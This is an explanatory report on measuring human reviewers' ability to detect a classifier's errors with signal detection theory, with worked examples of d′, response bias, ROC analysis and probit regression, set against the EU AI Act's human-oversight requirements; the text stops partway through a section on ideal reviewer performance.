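# Measuring how well people notice a classifier's errors with signal detection theory

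## What is being measured, and why accuracy is not enough

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a set of categories. It may sort photographs by the animal in them, or job applicants into those to invite and those to turn down. The category it assigns is its output, and the share of outputs that are wrong is its error rate. To catch these errors, many organisations have a person, the reviewer, check each output. The reviewer flags an output if they judge it wrong and otherwise accepts it.

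Some reviewers may catch more mistakes than others because they are better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, or because they flag more outputs overall. Signal detection theory gives separate scores for this ability and this tendency to flag. It is a statistical account of decisions under uncertainty that psychologists have used since the 1950s. Here the "signal" is a wrong output, and the reviewer detects it by flagging it.

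### The four outcomes

An output is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either flags or accepts it. The textbook names for the four combinations are these:

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is wrong** | Hit | Miss |
| **Output is right** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

"Correct rejection" is an awkward name here because the reviewer accepts the output and rejects the idea that something is wrong with it. The names also depend on the choice of signal. If a study treats correct outputs as the signal, a hit is a correct output that the reviewer accepted, so the study's figures need to be converted before they are compared with figures from studies that treat errors as the signal.

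The table has four cells, but only two are independent, according to the article on signal detection theory in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. A reviewer who flags 70% of the wrong outputs necessarily accepts the other 30%. The hit rate (the share of wrong outputs she flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of right outputs she flags) therefore describe the whole table.

### Why percent correct misleads

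The percentage of judgements that were correct, which is the measure most people would use, can be high even when a reviewer catches no errors. Suppose a classifier gives 100 outputs and 80 of them are right. A reviewer who accepts all 100, perhaps without looking, scores 80% but catches none of the 20 errors. The next table compares her with three other imaginary reviewers of the same outputs.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs flagged (of 20) | Right outputs flagged (of 80) | Percent correct | Agreement with the classifier |
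|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| Flags 20 outputs at random (average result) | 4 | 16 | 68% | 80% |
| Finds most errors, with some false alarms | 15 | 20 | 75% | 65% |
| Flags exactly the wrong outputs | 20 | 0 | 100% | 80% |

The reviewer who finds 15 of the 20 errors has lower accuracy than the one who does nothing, because her 20 false alarms outnumber her 15 hits. Agreement with the classifier, which researchers often report as a measure of reliance, is no better a guide, because random flagging and perfect flagging both give 80% agreement. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), a paper on the design of AI decision aids, criticises evaluations in human-computer interaction on similar grounds. Accuracy and agreement do not show whether a design has changed how much evidence people want before they decide.

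Percent correct also depends on the classifier's error rate. The reviewer who accepts everything scores 95% when the classifier errs on 5% of outputs and 50% when it errs on half of them, even though she behaves the same way in both cases.

When half of a classifier's outputs are wrong, people can't score well by accepting everything, but accuracy can still mislead. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two people who try to pick out faces they have studied from an equal number of new ones, so the signal is an old face. One says "old" to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones, and is correct 84% of the time. The other says "old" to 98% of the old faces and half of the new ones, and is correct 74% of the time. On the simplest assumptions of signal detection theory, their memories are equally good, and the second person scores lower because they are readier to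 say "old".

Testing people only on wrong outputs is even worse. An employer who plants 25 errors and counts how many are caught will give full marks to someone who flags everything. The same article describes the equivalent mistake in memory research, where an experimenter shows participants only faces they have seen before and counts how many they recognise. It reports that this mistake is still surprisingly common.

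### Sensitivity and response bias

A reviewer looks at a photograph of a dog that a classifier has labeled "wolf". The ears and coat look like a wolf's, but the collar suggests a dog. These details give her some evidence that the label is wrong, and the amount of evidence varies from photograph to photograph. On average, wrong labels produce more evidence of error than correct ones, but the two ranges overlap because some wrong labels look fine and some correct ones look odd. She has to decide how much evidence is enough to flag a label, and that threshold is her criterion.

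Sensitivity is the distance between the evidence that wrong outputs typically produce and the evidence that right outputs typically produce, relative to the scatter around each. (Medical writers use the same word for the hit rate alone.) Response bias is where a reviewer sets the criterion. A reviewer with a high criterion flags few outputs, so she raises few false alarms but misses many errors. If she lowers it, her hit rate and false-alarm rate both rise, but her sensitivity stays the same. The hit rate and false-alarm rate together give the standard indices, d′ ("d-prime") for sensitivity and c for response bias.

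The appropriate criterion depends on the consequences of each kind of error and on how common signals are. In *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, O'Brien and Feldman use the example of a telephone that may be ringing behind loud music. Someone expecting an important call would rather get up for nothing than miss it. O'Brien and Feldman would also expect fewer "yes" answers as signals become rarer. For reviewers, a low criterion therefore makes sense when a missed error could injure a patient and a false alarm takes only a minute to check. Reluctance to flag may be reasonable when the classifier is nearly always right.

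The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the idea behind the theory to Carl Friedrich Gauss, who showed in the early 1800s that repeated measurements of one quantity scatter around its true value in a bell-shaped pattern, the normal distribution. In 1860 Gustav Fechner proposed that sensations scatter in the same way. A person who compares an 18-gram weight with a 20-gram weight will sometimes judge the lighter one heavier, and how often this happens can be used to measure how far apart the two weights feel. In 1927 Louis Thurstone extended the reasoning to things without a physical scale, such as preferences between brands. The modern theory emerged in the early 1950s from statistics and from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical events. A 1954 paper by Tanner and Swets dealt with the yes/no task, in which the observer sees one item at a time and decides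 whether the signal is there, as a person does when flagging or accepting a classifier's output.

O'Brien and Feldman argue that signal detection theory applies even when a reviewer can see the photograph and the label clearly, because uncertainty need not arise in the senses, although many people still associate the theory with faint lights and tones. Someone sorting school photographs into former classmates and strangers sees every face clearly but still hesitates, because faces resemble one another and memory is patchy. In their experiment, people used numerical gauges and an automated expert's advice to decide whether a system was working normally or failing. The signal was a fault in the system, not a mistake by the automated expert, but the judgement is similar to a reviewer's.

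### The argument from human oversight

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue for applying signal detection theory to people who supervise AI. Laws and ethical guidelines call for human oversight in high-risk settings to reduce risk. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The risks come from outputs that are inaccurate or unfair, and Langer and colleagues use "error" for both. A person cannot correct an error she has not noticed, so oversight works only if she detects errors reliably.

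Oversight needs people who can detect errors, but that is not all it needs. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions. The person must have the power to change the system or its effects, know enough about the situation, be in control of their own actions and intend to reduce the risk. Error detection is part of knowing enough. A reviewer with very high sensitivity will still not reduce any risk if their stop button doesn't work.

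Still, there is good reason to check whether people detect errors instead of assuming they do. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), the privacy authority for EU institutions, cautions that just including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, an experiment with physicians, suggests that they may find AI malfunctions hard to detect.

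Langer and colleagues propose studying sensitivity and response bias separately, since features of the task, the system and the person may affect either one. The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. A reviewer who misses half of the errors may be unable to tell them from correct outputs, in which case she needs better information or more skill. Or she may suspect many of them but flag only the most obvious, in which case new instructions or incentives may be enough.

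Separating sensitivity from the criterion also guards against improvements that are not real. Under Article 14, overseers should stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), a legal analysis, warns that measures against this bias can lead people to discount good outputs as well. Such a measure may only lower the reviewer's criterion, which raises both hits and false alarms without making her better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. A study that counted only the errors she caught would record this as an improvement.

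Some evidence from a neighbouring field suggests that sensitivity and response bias respond to different things. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026) applied signal detection theory to people's judgements about discrimination in companies. Across three studies, how much harm the discriminatory outcomes caused had a small effect on sensitivity and a large effect on response bias. Because the signal was discrimination rather than a classifier's error, the effects may differ in size for people reviewing a classifier.

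### The need for a known right answer

Calculating the hit rate and the false-alarm rate requires counting the wrong and right outputs, so somebody has to know the right answer for every item in the test. This is the method's main requirement, and it can go unmet in two quite different ways.

Researchers often take the right answers from labels that people assigned by hand, and people make mistakes. Suppose there are two categories, the classifier is right on 80 of 100 outputs, and 5% of the labels are wrong, spread evenly. Four of the 80 right outputs then count as errors, and one of the 20 wrong outputs counts as right. A flawless reviewer flags the 20 outputs that are actually wrong. Judged by the labels, she finds 19 of 23 errors, a hit rate of 83%, and raises one false alarm.

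The distortion grows as the classifier improves. If the classifier is right on 960 of 1,000 outputs, the same 5% of bad labels makes 48 correct outputs look like errors and hides 2 real errors. Only 38 of the 86 apparent errors are real, so the flawless reviewer's hit rate drops to 44%. The problem is somewhat milder with more than two categories, because a wrong label will often still differ from a wrong output. A low hit rate against a very accurate classifier may therefore be due more to bad labels than to reviewers missing errors.

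Mislabelled items can be corrected by checking the labels. The check should cover the whole set, because rechecking only the items on which reviewers and labels disagree would bias the result in the reviewers' favour. Dropping every item on which the checkers differ gives cleaner labels, but it probably also makes the test easier than the job itself.

Unfairness is a harder case because people can agree on every fact about a decision and still disagree about whether it was fair, so more checking may not settle it. In *A missed opportunity*, Merritt (2026) recommends signal detection methods for research on everyday prejudice, but notes that people often disagree about whether an incident reflects bias, and lists creating large and valid sets of test items among the practical difficulties. Formal definitions do not remove the problem. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements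 in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) observe that fairness has multiple definitions which cannot all hold at once, so an output may be an error under one and acceptable under another.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker answer that anyone who applies the theory to unfairness must first choose a standard. In their example, which Laux and Ruschemeier retell, the provider of a hiring system adopts the rule that the selection rate for a minority group must be at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men for interview. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.40, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. This result is unfair by the provider's rule, so a reviewer who flags it scores a hit.

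In this example, the reviewer judges a batch of decisions as one item, rather than a single decision, because a single invitation has no selection rate. A test with 50 items would therefore need 50 batches. The rule is also coarse with groups this small. Once the system has invited four men, it must invite at least four women to satisfy the rule, which is already exact parity.

A chosen standard also does not bind everyone. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, may consider the selection fair on the same figures. Laux and Ruschemeier add that a reviewer who must protect fundamental rights would have to consider EU non-discrimination law instead of the provider's statistic, and that this law has so far relied more on context and judicial intuition than on numbers. For judicial decisions, they argue that no right answer exists outside the legal procedure. A reviewer who accepts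 the three-to-four selection therefore makes a miss under the provider's rule, but might make a correct rejection under the law.

Choosing a standard makes it possible to measure how well people notice departures from that standard, but their scores will also depend on whether they agree with it. A reviewer who would draw the line at 70% instead of 80% will appear reluctant to flag. One who ignores selection rates and studies the candidates' qualifications may rank the batches in a different order, and so appear to have low sensitivity. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* offers some support for the concern about response bias, because it attributes the effect of harm on response bias to observers' own views of what a fair standard would be. Researchers can reduce the problem by telling reviewers in advance which standard to apply. Without that instruction, a low score may reflect only disagreement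 with the standard.

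## Calculating sensitivity and response bias

When every output in a test has a known right answer, a reviewer's sensitivity and response bias can be calculated from two proportions, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Suppose a classifier gives 100 outputs and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer flags 12 of the 20 wrong outputs and 8 of the 80 right ones. Her hit rate, H, is 12/20, or 0.60, and her false-alarm rate, F, is 8/80, or 0.10. She judges 84 of the 100 outputs correctly.

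### Two distributions and a cut-off

The calculation starts from how wrong each output looks to the reviewer, which she compares with her criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, call this impression the decision variable. Sometimes researchers can observe the decision variable directly. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, a psychologist diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder when a child scores 10 or more on a behaviour checklist, so the decision variable is the score and the criterion is 10. Researchers can't observe a reviewer's impression of a photograph and its label, so they have to infer it from what she flags.

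The model assumes that the apparent wrongness of right outputs follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (the scatter around the mean) of 1. These two values are arbitrary, since impressions have no natural scale. For wrong outputs, apparent wrongness follows a second normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a higher mean. The distance between the two means is d′.

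The criterion is a cut-off point k on this scale. F is the share of the right outputs' distribution that lies above k, and H is the share of the wrong outputs' distribution that lies above it. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, then:

F = Φ(−k)

H = Φ(d′ − k)

The function z reverses Φ by turning a proportion back into a position on the normal curve. It gives z(F) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k, and subtracting the first from the second removes the cut-off:

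d′ = z(H) − z(F)

For the reviewer above, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28. Her d′ is therefore 1.53, and her cut-off lies 1.28 standard deviations above the average right output. The Excel formula for d′ in Stanislaw and Todorov's paper is NORMSINV(H) − NORMSINV(F).

A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones. Negative values can arise by chance or when the reviewer mixes up the two buttons. Because standard deviations are hard to picture, the next table translates d′ into percentages. The two middle columns apply to a reviewer with no response bias. The last column applies to a test in which she sees one wrong and one right output together and has to identify the wrong one.

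| d′ | Wrong outputs flagged | Right outputs flagged | Correct choices between two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 69% | 31% | 76% |
| 2 | 84% | 16% | 92% |
| 3 | 93% | 7% | 98% |

### Two measures of response bias

The two curves cross halfway between their means, at d′/2. A reviewer whose cut-off is there favours neither answer. The index c is the distance from this neutral point to her actual cut-off:

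c = k − d′/2 = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The first reviewer's neutral point is at 0.77 and her cut-off is at 1.28, so c is 0.51. The positive value means she is reluctant to flag. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c. This reverses the meaning of positive and negative values, so readers should check each paper's formula before comparing values of c between papers.

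An older index, β, compares the heights of the two curves at the cut-off. At 1.28 the curve for wrong outputs is 2.2 times as high as the curve for right ones, so the reviewer's β is 2.2. A value of 1 means no bias, and values above 1 mean reluctance to flag. Anyone who knows d′ can convert between the two indices:

ln β = d′ × c

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Stanislaw and Todorov report that many authors now recommend c, partly because, unlike β, it does not change with sensitivity. With c fixed at 0.51, β is 1.3 for a reviewer whose d′ is 0.5 and 4.7 for one whose d′ is 3. When d′ is 0, β is always 1, so it cannot measure bias. A reviewer who flags 90% of outputs at random has a β of 1, which would mean that she has no bias, but her c of −1.28 shows a strong bias toward flagging. β is still useful for calculating the best criterion.

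A second reviewer with the same d′ of 1.53 but a c of 0 would have a hit rate of 0.78 and a false-alarm rate of 0.22. On average he would catch between 15 and 16 of the 20 errors, compared with the first reviewer's 12, but he would judge only about 78% of the outputs correctly, compared with her 84%. The two are equally able to tell errors from correct outputs, but she scores higher because four fifths of the outputs are correct and she flags few of those.

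Samara (2026), in *Signal detection theory with multilevel models for dyadic judgments*, writes accuracy as a formula that shows where this advantage comes from. With π for the error rate:

accuracy = π × H + (1 − π) × (1 − F)

The second reviewer is right 78% of the time at any error rate, because he is equally accurate on correct and incorrect outputs. The first reviewer's accuracy falls from 84% to 75% if the error rate rises from 20% to 50%, and it matches the second reviewer's at an error rate of about 40%.

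The distinction between sensitivity and response bias has mattered in inspection work. Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in response bias. They also describe how radiologists in the 1940s were puzzled to find that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently. Different response biases were part of the explanation. Radiologists were then told to go through all the images with a low criterion first, and to re-examine the positive ones with a high criterion.

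### Choosing between two outputs

Another kind of test does away with the cut-off. The researcher shows a wrong output and a right one side by side, and the reviewer picks the one she thinks is wrong. According to the model, she picks whichever looks more wrong. The difference between her two impressions has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, because it combines the scatter of both. She chooses correctly if the difference is above zero, which happens with probability Φ(d′/√2). Turning this around gives:

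d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct)

Both reviewers should therefore choose correctly on about 86% of such pairs. In *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations*, Nichols, Rathgeb and colleagues (2022) recommend this design for studying how well people spot doctored passport photographs. They describe tasks that show one image at a time as exceptionally prone to response bias, and consider its effect minimal when images are shown in pairs, as long as the researcher randomises and balances the order.

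The formula assumes that the reviewer has no preference for the left-hand or right-hand output. A paired test also cannot measure how readily reviewers flag outputs as errors, because they must pick exactly one output from each pair. An organisation that wants to know how many errors its reviewers will let through still needs a test that shows one output at a time.

Researchers use "forced choice" in different ways. Nichols and colleagues use it for any test with fixed response options, even if only one image is on the screen. *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) uses "two-alternative forced-choice" for a test in which people watched one video at a time and answered "lie" or "truth". This report calls that a yes/no task, and the formula with √2 gives the wrong d′ for it. The shortcut for a yes/no task is 2 × z(proportion correct), which works only if the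 person has no response bias. It gives the right d′ for the second reviewer but gives 1.99 for the first, whose actual d′ is 1.53.

### Rates of 0 and 1

If a reviewer catches all 20 errors, her hit rate is 1 and the formula for d′ gives no finite value. No finite point on the normal curve has all or none of the distribution below it, so z(1) is infinite and z(0) is minus infinity. Stanislaw and Todorov say that extreme rates are likely when the signals are easy to spot, the test is short, or people have a very high or very low criterion. A reviewer with a perfect hit rate would probably miss an error if she had more to find, so her true sensitivity is unlikely to be infinite.

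There are two common corrections for rates of 0 or 1. The log-linear rule adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and adds 1 to the number of wrong outputs and to the number of right ones. Its advocates apply it to everyone, including people whose rates are not extreme. The other correction changes only extreme rates, replacing 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of outputs on which the rate is based.

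For a reviewer who flags all 20 wrong outputs and 8 of the 80 right ones, the two rules give nearly the same d′, 3.23 and 3.24. The rules differ more for reviewers whose rates need no correction, such as the first reviewer. The log-linear rule lowers her d′ from 1.53 to 1.49, while the other rule leaves it unchanged.

*Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values* (Hautus, 1995) compared the rules on simulated observers with a known d′. The tests ran from 20 to 400 trials, with 10,000 simulations for each combination of settings. The log-linear rule usually came closer to the true d′, and on average it always underestimated it. Repairing only extreme rates could lead to an overestimate or an underestimate. When the true d′ was 3, the false-alarm rate 0.05 and the test 100 trials long, the log-linear rule gave an average of 2.98 and the other rule 3.12.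 Errors were larger when observers said "yes" to almost everything. With a true d′ of 1, a false-alarm rate of 0.95 and 100 trials, repairing only extreme rates gave an average of 0.56.

These results make the log-linear rule the better default, though it can inflate d′ when wrong outputs are scarce. Someone who flags a tenth of the outputs at random might flag 2 of the 20 wrong ones and 8 of the 80 right ones, for a d′ of 0. The correction raises this d′ to 0.07, because the added half-hit raises the hit rate more than the added half-false-alarm raises the false-alarm rate.

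With either rule, the result depends partly on the size of the test. Two reviewers might both catch every error and have a false-alarm rate of 0.10. If one test contained 5 errors and the other 100, correcting only the extreme rates gives d′ values of 2.56 and 3.86. This gap comes only from the number of errors in each test. A longer or harder test would therefore help a study with many corrected scores more than a better correction would. Researchers sometimes combine several people's counts before calculating the rates, but Stanislaw and Todorov advise this only for people with similar sensitivity and response bias.

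### When errors vary more than right outputs

So far both distributions have had the same standard deviation. Stanislaw and Todorov call this assumption particularly suspect, and there is reason to doubt it for a classifier's outputs because some errors are much easier to notice than others. A classifier may label a bus "banana", which anyone would notice, or a husky "wolf", which few people would. How wrong an output looks may therefore vary much more among wrong outputs than among right ones.

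If the wrong outputs have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the hit rate becomes Φ((μ − k)/σ), while the false-alarm rate is still Φ(−k). Combining the two gives:

z(H) = μ/σ + (1/σ) × z(F)

This equation traces a straight line as the reviewer's cut-off moves. The line's slope is 1/σ, the standard deviation for right outputs divided by the standard deviation for wrong ones. A slope of 1 means that right and wrong outputs vary equally, and a slope below 1 means that wrong outputs vary more. Plotting H against F, without the z, gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the straight-line version is called the z-ROC.

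Suppose the first reviewer's slope is 0.6. She is told to be less cautious, and her false-alarm rate rises from 0.10 to 0.30. On the line through her original rates, her hit rate rises from 0.60 to 0.76. Her d′, calculated in the usual way, drops from 1.53 to 1.23, as if she had become worse at the task, although only her cut-off has moved. If she were instead told to be very cautious and her false-alarm rate fell to 0.01, her d′ would appear to rise to 1.95.

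The index d_a avoids this problem by dividing the distance between the means by a kind of average of the two standard deviations (the square root of their mean square). With s for the slope:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

This is 1.24 for the reviewer both before and after the instruction. When the slope is 1, d_a equals d′.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) also measures sensitivity. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output looks more wrong to the reviewer than a randomly chosen right one, which is also the proportion of correct choices in the paired test. The AUC is 0.5 for a reviewer who cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones and 1 for a reviewer who always can. If both distributions are normal, it equals Φ(d_a/√2), which is 0.81 for the first reviewer. Assuming equal standard deviations would have given 0.86.

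Two reviewers with the same AUC can differ in ways that matter in practice. For example, one may catch more errors than the other at low false-alarm rates. If an organisation can recheck only 5% of the correct outputs, it should compare hit rates at a 5% false-alarm rate as well as AUC.

### Confidence ratings

A researcher cannot tell from a plain flag-or-accept test whether the standard deviations are equal, because its single pair of rates gives only one point on the ROC curve, and a line of any slope can pass through one point. The researcher could get more points by testing the same reviewer several times with instructions to be more or less cautious, but it is quicker to have the reviewer rate each output on a scale from "surely right" to "surely wrong".

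The researcher then treats the ratings as if they came from several reviewers with different cut-offs. First only the top rating counts as a flag, then the top two, and so on. A scale with four ratings gives three points on the curve. The next table uses invented ratings for the first reviewer. Its second row matches her original hit and false-alarm rates.

| Rating | Wrong outputs (of 20) | Right outputs (of 80) | H if this rating and above count as flags | F | d′ |
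|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surely wrong | 8 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.025 | 1.71 |
| Probably wrong | 4 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.53 |
| Probably right | 3 | 16 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Surely right | 5 | 56 | 1 | 1 | – |

d′ falls steadily across the first three rows, whereas it would stay about the same if the standard deviations were equal. A straight line fitted to the three points after the z transformation has a slope of about 0.65 and an intercept of about 1.03. Stanislaw and Todorov give the area as Φ(intercept/√(1 + slope²)), which is 0.81 here, and d_a is 1.23. Joining the points of the ordinary ROC curve with straight lines gives an area of 0.79. That method generally underestimates sensitivity because the true curve lies above the lines.

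With only 20 errors, a slope of 0.65 could easily be due to chance. Chance also affects both coordinates of each point, so an ordinary regression line is not ideal. Specialised programs instead fit all the ratings at once.

The rating scale must record how wrong the output looks. Many studies instead ask people to flag or accept the output and then rate their confidence in that decision, so "very confident" can mean either surely wrong or surely right. Researchers can still build the ROC curve from these answers by ordering them as confident flag, unsure flag, unsure acceptance and confident acceptance.

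Ratings also reduce the problem of rates of 0 and 1. Hautus points out that people will use the whole scale with some training, and that merging neighbouring categories removes most of the remaining extreme rates. The estimate then uses rates that the reviewer actually produced. But people need that training, and rating is a different task from the flag-or-accept decision that most reviewers make at work.

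### A′ and B″

Some researchers avoid the normal distribution by using A′ ("A-prime") for sensitivity and B″ ("B-double-prime") for response bias. Both need only one pair of rates and simple arithmetic, and both usually survive rates of 0 or 1. For a reviewer whose hit rate is at least as high as her false-alarm rate:

A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

B″ = [H(1 − H) − F(1 − F)] / [H(1 − H) + F(1 − F)]

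A′ estimates the area under the ROC curve, so it normally runs from 0.5 to 1. B″ runs from −1 to 1, and positive values mean the reviewer is reluctant to flag. The first reviewer has an A′ of 0.85 and a B″ of 0.45.

These measures depend on assumptions, even though researchers call them "nonparametric". Countless ROC curves pass through a single point, so any formula that computes an area from that point implicitly assumes a family of curves. If the family is wrong for the task, A′ will change with the criterion, just as d′ does when its own assumptions fail. For example, if the standard deviations are equal and d′ stays at 1.53, A′ is 0.86 for a reviewer with no bias and 0.79 for one so cautious that her false-alarm rate is 0.01. A′ also doesn't solve the problem of unequal standard deviations in the earlier example. When the first reviewer's false-alarm rate rises from 0.10 to 0.30, A′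 falls from 0.85 to 0.82, although the area under her curve stays at 0.81.

B″ has the same defect as β. It is 0 whenever the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate, so someone who flags 90% of outputs at random appears to have no bias. Grier, who devised B″ in 1971, published only the formula above. Stanislaw and Todorov note that it gives the wrong sign when the false-alarm rate is higher than the hit rate.

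Stanislaw and Todorov cite opposing views of A′. Macmillan and Creelman argue against it, while Donaldson suggests that it may estimate sensitivity better than d′ when the standard deviations differ. Stanislaw and Todorov prefer the area under the ROC curve calculated from ratings. If a study has only flags and acceptances, it is most useful to report H and F, so that readers can calculate whichever index they prefer.

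### The same analysis as a regression

Real experiments usually compare conditions, such as reviewing with and without a hint. Researchers can calculate d′ for each person in each condition and then compare the averages, or they can get the same quantities directly from a regression on the individual judgements. The suitable kind is a probit regression, which predicts the z-value of a probability. For a single reviewer it is:

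z(probability of flagging) = b₀ + b₁ × wrong

The variable "wrong" is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. For right outputs the equation reduces to b₀, which is z(F). For wrong outputs it gives b₀ + b₁, which is z(H). The coefficient b₁ is therefore z(H) − z(F), or d′. As Samara shows, c is −(b₀ + b₁/2) with this coding. The first reviewer's coefficients are −1.28 and 1.53, which give the same c of 0.51 as before. If a study codes wrong outputs as ½ and right ones as −½, the intercept is −c.

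Now suppose that the first reviewer judges another 100 outputs with a hint, such as the classifier's confidence score. She flags 16 of the 20 wrong outputs and 16 of the 80 right ones. The regression needs two more terms:

z(probability of flagging) = b₀ + b₁ × wrong + b₂ × hint + b₃ × wrong × hint

The last coefficient, b₃, is for the interaction between the hint and whether the output is wrong. It equals the change in d′, which here is 0.15, from 1.53 to 1.68. The coefficient b₂ is the change in z(F), which is 0.44. The response bias, c, changes by −(b₂ + b₃/2), or −0.51, and ends at 0, though b₂ alone is easily mistaken for this change. The reviewer catches four more errors with the hint, almost entirely because she is more willing to flag outputs. If d′ had stayed at 1.53 and only c had fallen to 0, she would still have caught between 15 and 16 errors.

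The outcome in this regression has to be whether the reviewer flagged the output. If a researcher instead uses whether the reviewer was correct, and compares only the two conditions, the regression estimates a difference in accuracy, which again mixes sensitivity with response bias. Many published studies use logistic regression, which works the same way on a different scale. Multiplying its coefficients by about 0.55 roughly converts them to the scale of d′. For the first reviewer without the hint, the logistic coefficient of 2.60 becomes 1.43, a little below her d′ of 1.53.

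A simple probit regression still assumes equal standard deviations, and its estimate of d′ still goes towards infinity when the hit rate is 1. Models for ratings can relax the equal-variance assumption by estimating a separate standard deviation for wrong outputs. *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) is a step-by-step tutorial on fitting signal detection models as regressions.

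For the second problem, Zloteanu and Vuorre recommend a hierarchical model, which analyses all the reviewers together and uses the others' data to inform each reviewer's estimate. They argue that this makes corrections for extreme rates unnecessary. The model still makes an adjustment, though, because it moves the estimate for a reviewer with a perfect hit rate towards the group's average. Its advantage over adding 0.5 to a count is that the other reviewers' data determine the size of the adjustment.

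## How well a reviewer could do

A reviewer's hit rate and false-alarm rate mean little unless they are compared with what an ideal reviewer would have scored in her place. The ideal reviewer's scores depend on how accurate the classifier is, how well the actual reviewer could do its task herself, and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### The best criterion

A reviewer keeps the average cost of her mistakes as low as possible if she places her criterion where β, the ratio of the heights of the two curves, equals:

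β* = [(1 − π) / π] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

As before, π is the classifier's error rate. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) gives a version that assigns a value to each of the four outcomes. The loss from a false alarm is the value of accepting a correct output minus the value of flagging it, and the loss from a miss is the value of flagging a wrong output minus the value of accepting it. The best value of c is ln β* divided by d′.

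The reviewer from the previous section had a d′ of 1.53 and a c of 0.51, and checked a classifier that was wrong 20% of the time. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, β* is 4 and the best c is 0.91. With that c, she would flag 44% of the wrong outputs instead of 60%, and 5% of the right ones instead of 10%. Her accuracy would rise only from 84% to 85%, so she loses little by flagging more outputs than is ideal. Her actual β of 2.2 would be ideal if a miss were 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm.

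### A separate cut-off for each output

Suppose a classifier labels X-rays "fracture" or "no fracture", and a reviewer sees both the X-ray and the label. Robinson and Sorkin's contingent-criterion model (1985) describes how she might combine the two. She judges from the X-ray how likely a fracture is, and decides there is one if that likelihood is above a cut-off. She uses a low cut-off when the label is "fracture", so she agrees on fairly weak evidence, and a much higher one when the label is "no fracture".

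In Robinson and Sorkin's model, the reviewer makes a decision about the X-ray, which also accepts or flags the output. For example, a reviewer who decides "no fracture" when the output is "fracture" has flagged it. The formula for β* therefore gives the best cut-off for each kind of output, as long as π is the error rate among outputs of that kind. If 30% of "fracture" outputs and 5% of "no fracture" outputs are wrong, and both mistakes are equally bad, β* is 2.3 for "fracture" outputs and 19 for "no fracture" outputs.

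### Spotting errors is as hard as the task itself

The model also predicts how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Let d be her d′ for telling fractures from intact bones without help. Her impressions then have a mean of d/2 for X-rays with a fracture and −d/2 for those without, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases.

Among the X-rays that the classifier labels "fracture", her impression averages d/2 when the label is right, because the bone is broken, and −d/2 when it is wrong, because the bone is intact. These means are d apart. For X-rays labeled "no fracture", the means are swapped but still d apart. Her d′ for spotting the classifier's errors therefore equals her own d′ on the task, however accurate the classifier is.

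This derivation assumes that the intact bones the classifier gets wrong look the same to her as other intact bones. More generally, it assumes that her evidence is independent of the classifier's, given the true category. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) lists this independence among its simplifying assumptions.

The reviewer's errors will often be related to the classifier's. A shadow that resembles a crack may mislead both, and a blurred image is hard for both. The classifier's errors then come disproportionately from X-rays that the reviewer would also get wrong, so wrong outputs look more convincing to her than they would if the errors were unrelated. If the reviewer has a d′ of 1.5 and an unbiased classifier has a d′ of 2.0, a correlation of 0.5 between their evidence within each true category would lower her d′ for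 spotting errors from 1.5 to about 0.95.

A researcher can look for the effect of shared evidence by testing the same people on the same items without the classifier. If their d′ for spotting errors is well below their d′ on the task, shared evidence is one possible reason, and failing to use their own judgement is another. The researcher should calculate d′ separately for "fracture" and "no fracture" outputs, because pooling the two can distort d′ when the classifier's error rates or the reviewer's cut-offs differ between them.

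### Why the ideal reviewer misses most errors

Suppose that half of the X-rays show a fracture, the reviewer has a d′ of 1.5, the classifier is unbiased and has a d′ of 2.0, and their evidence is independent. Working alone, the reviewer would be right on 77% of the X-rays and the classifier on 84%.

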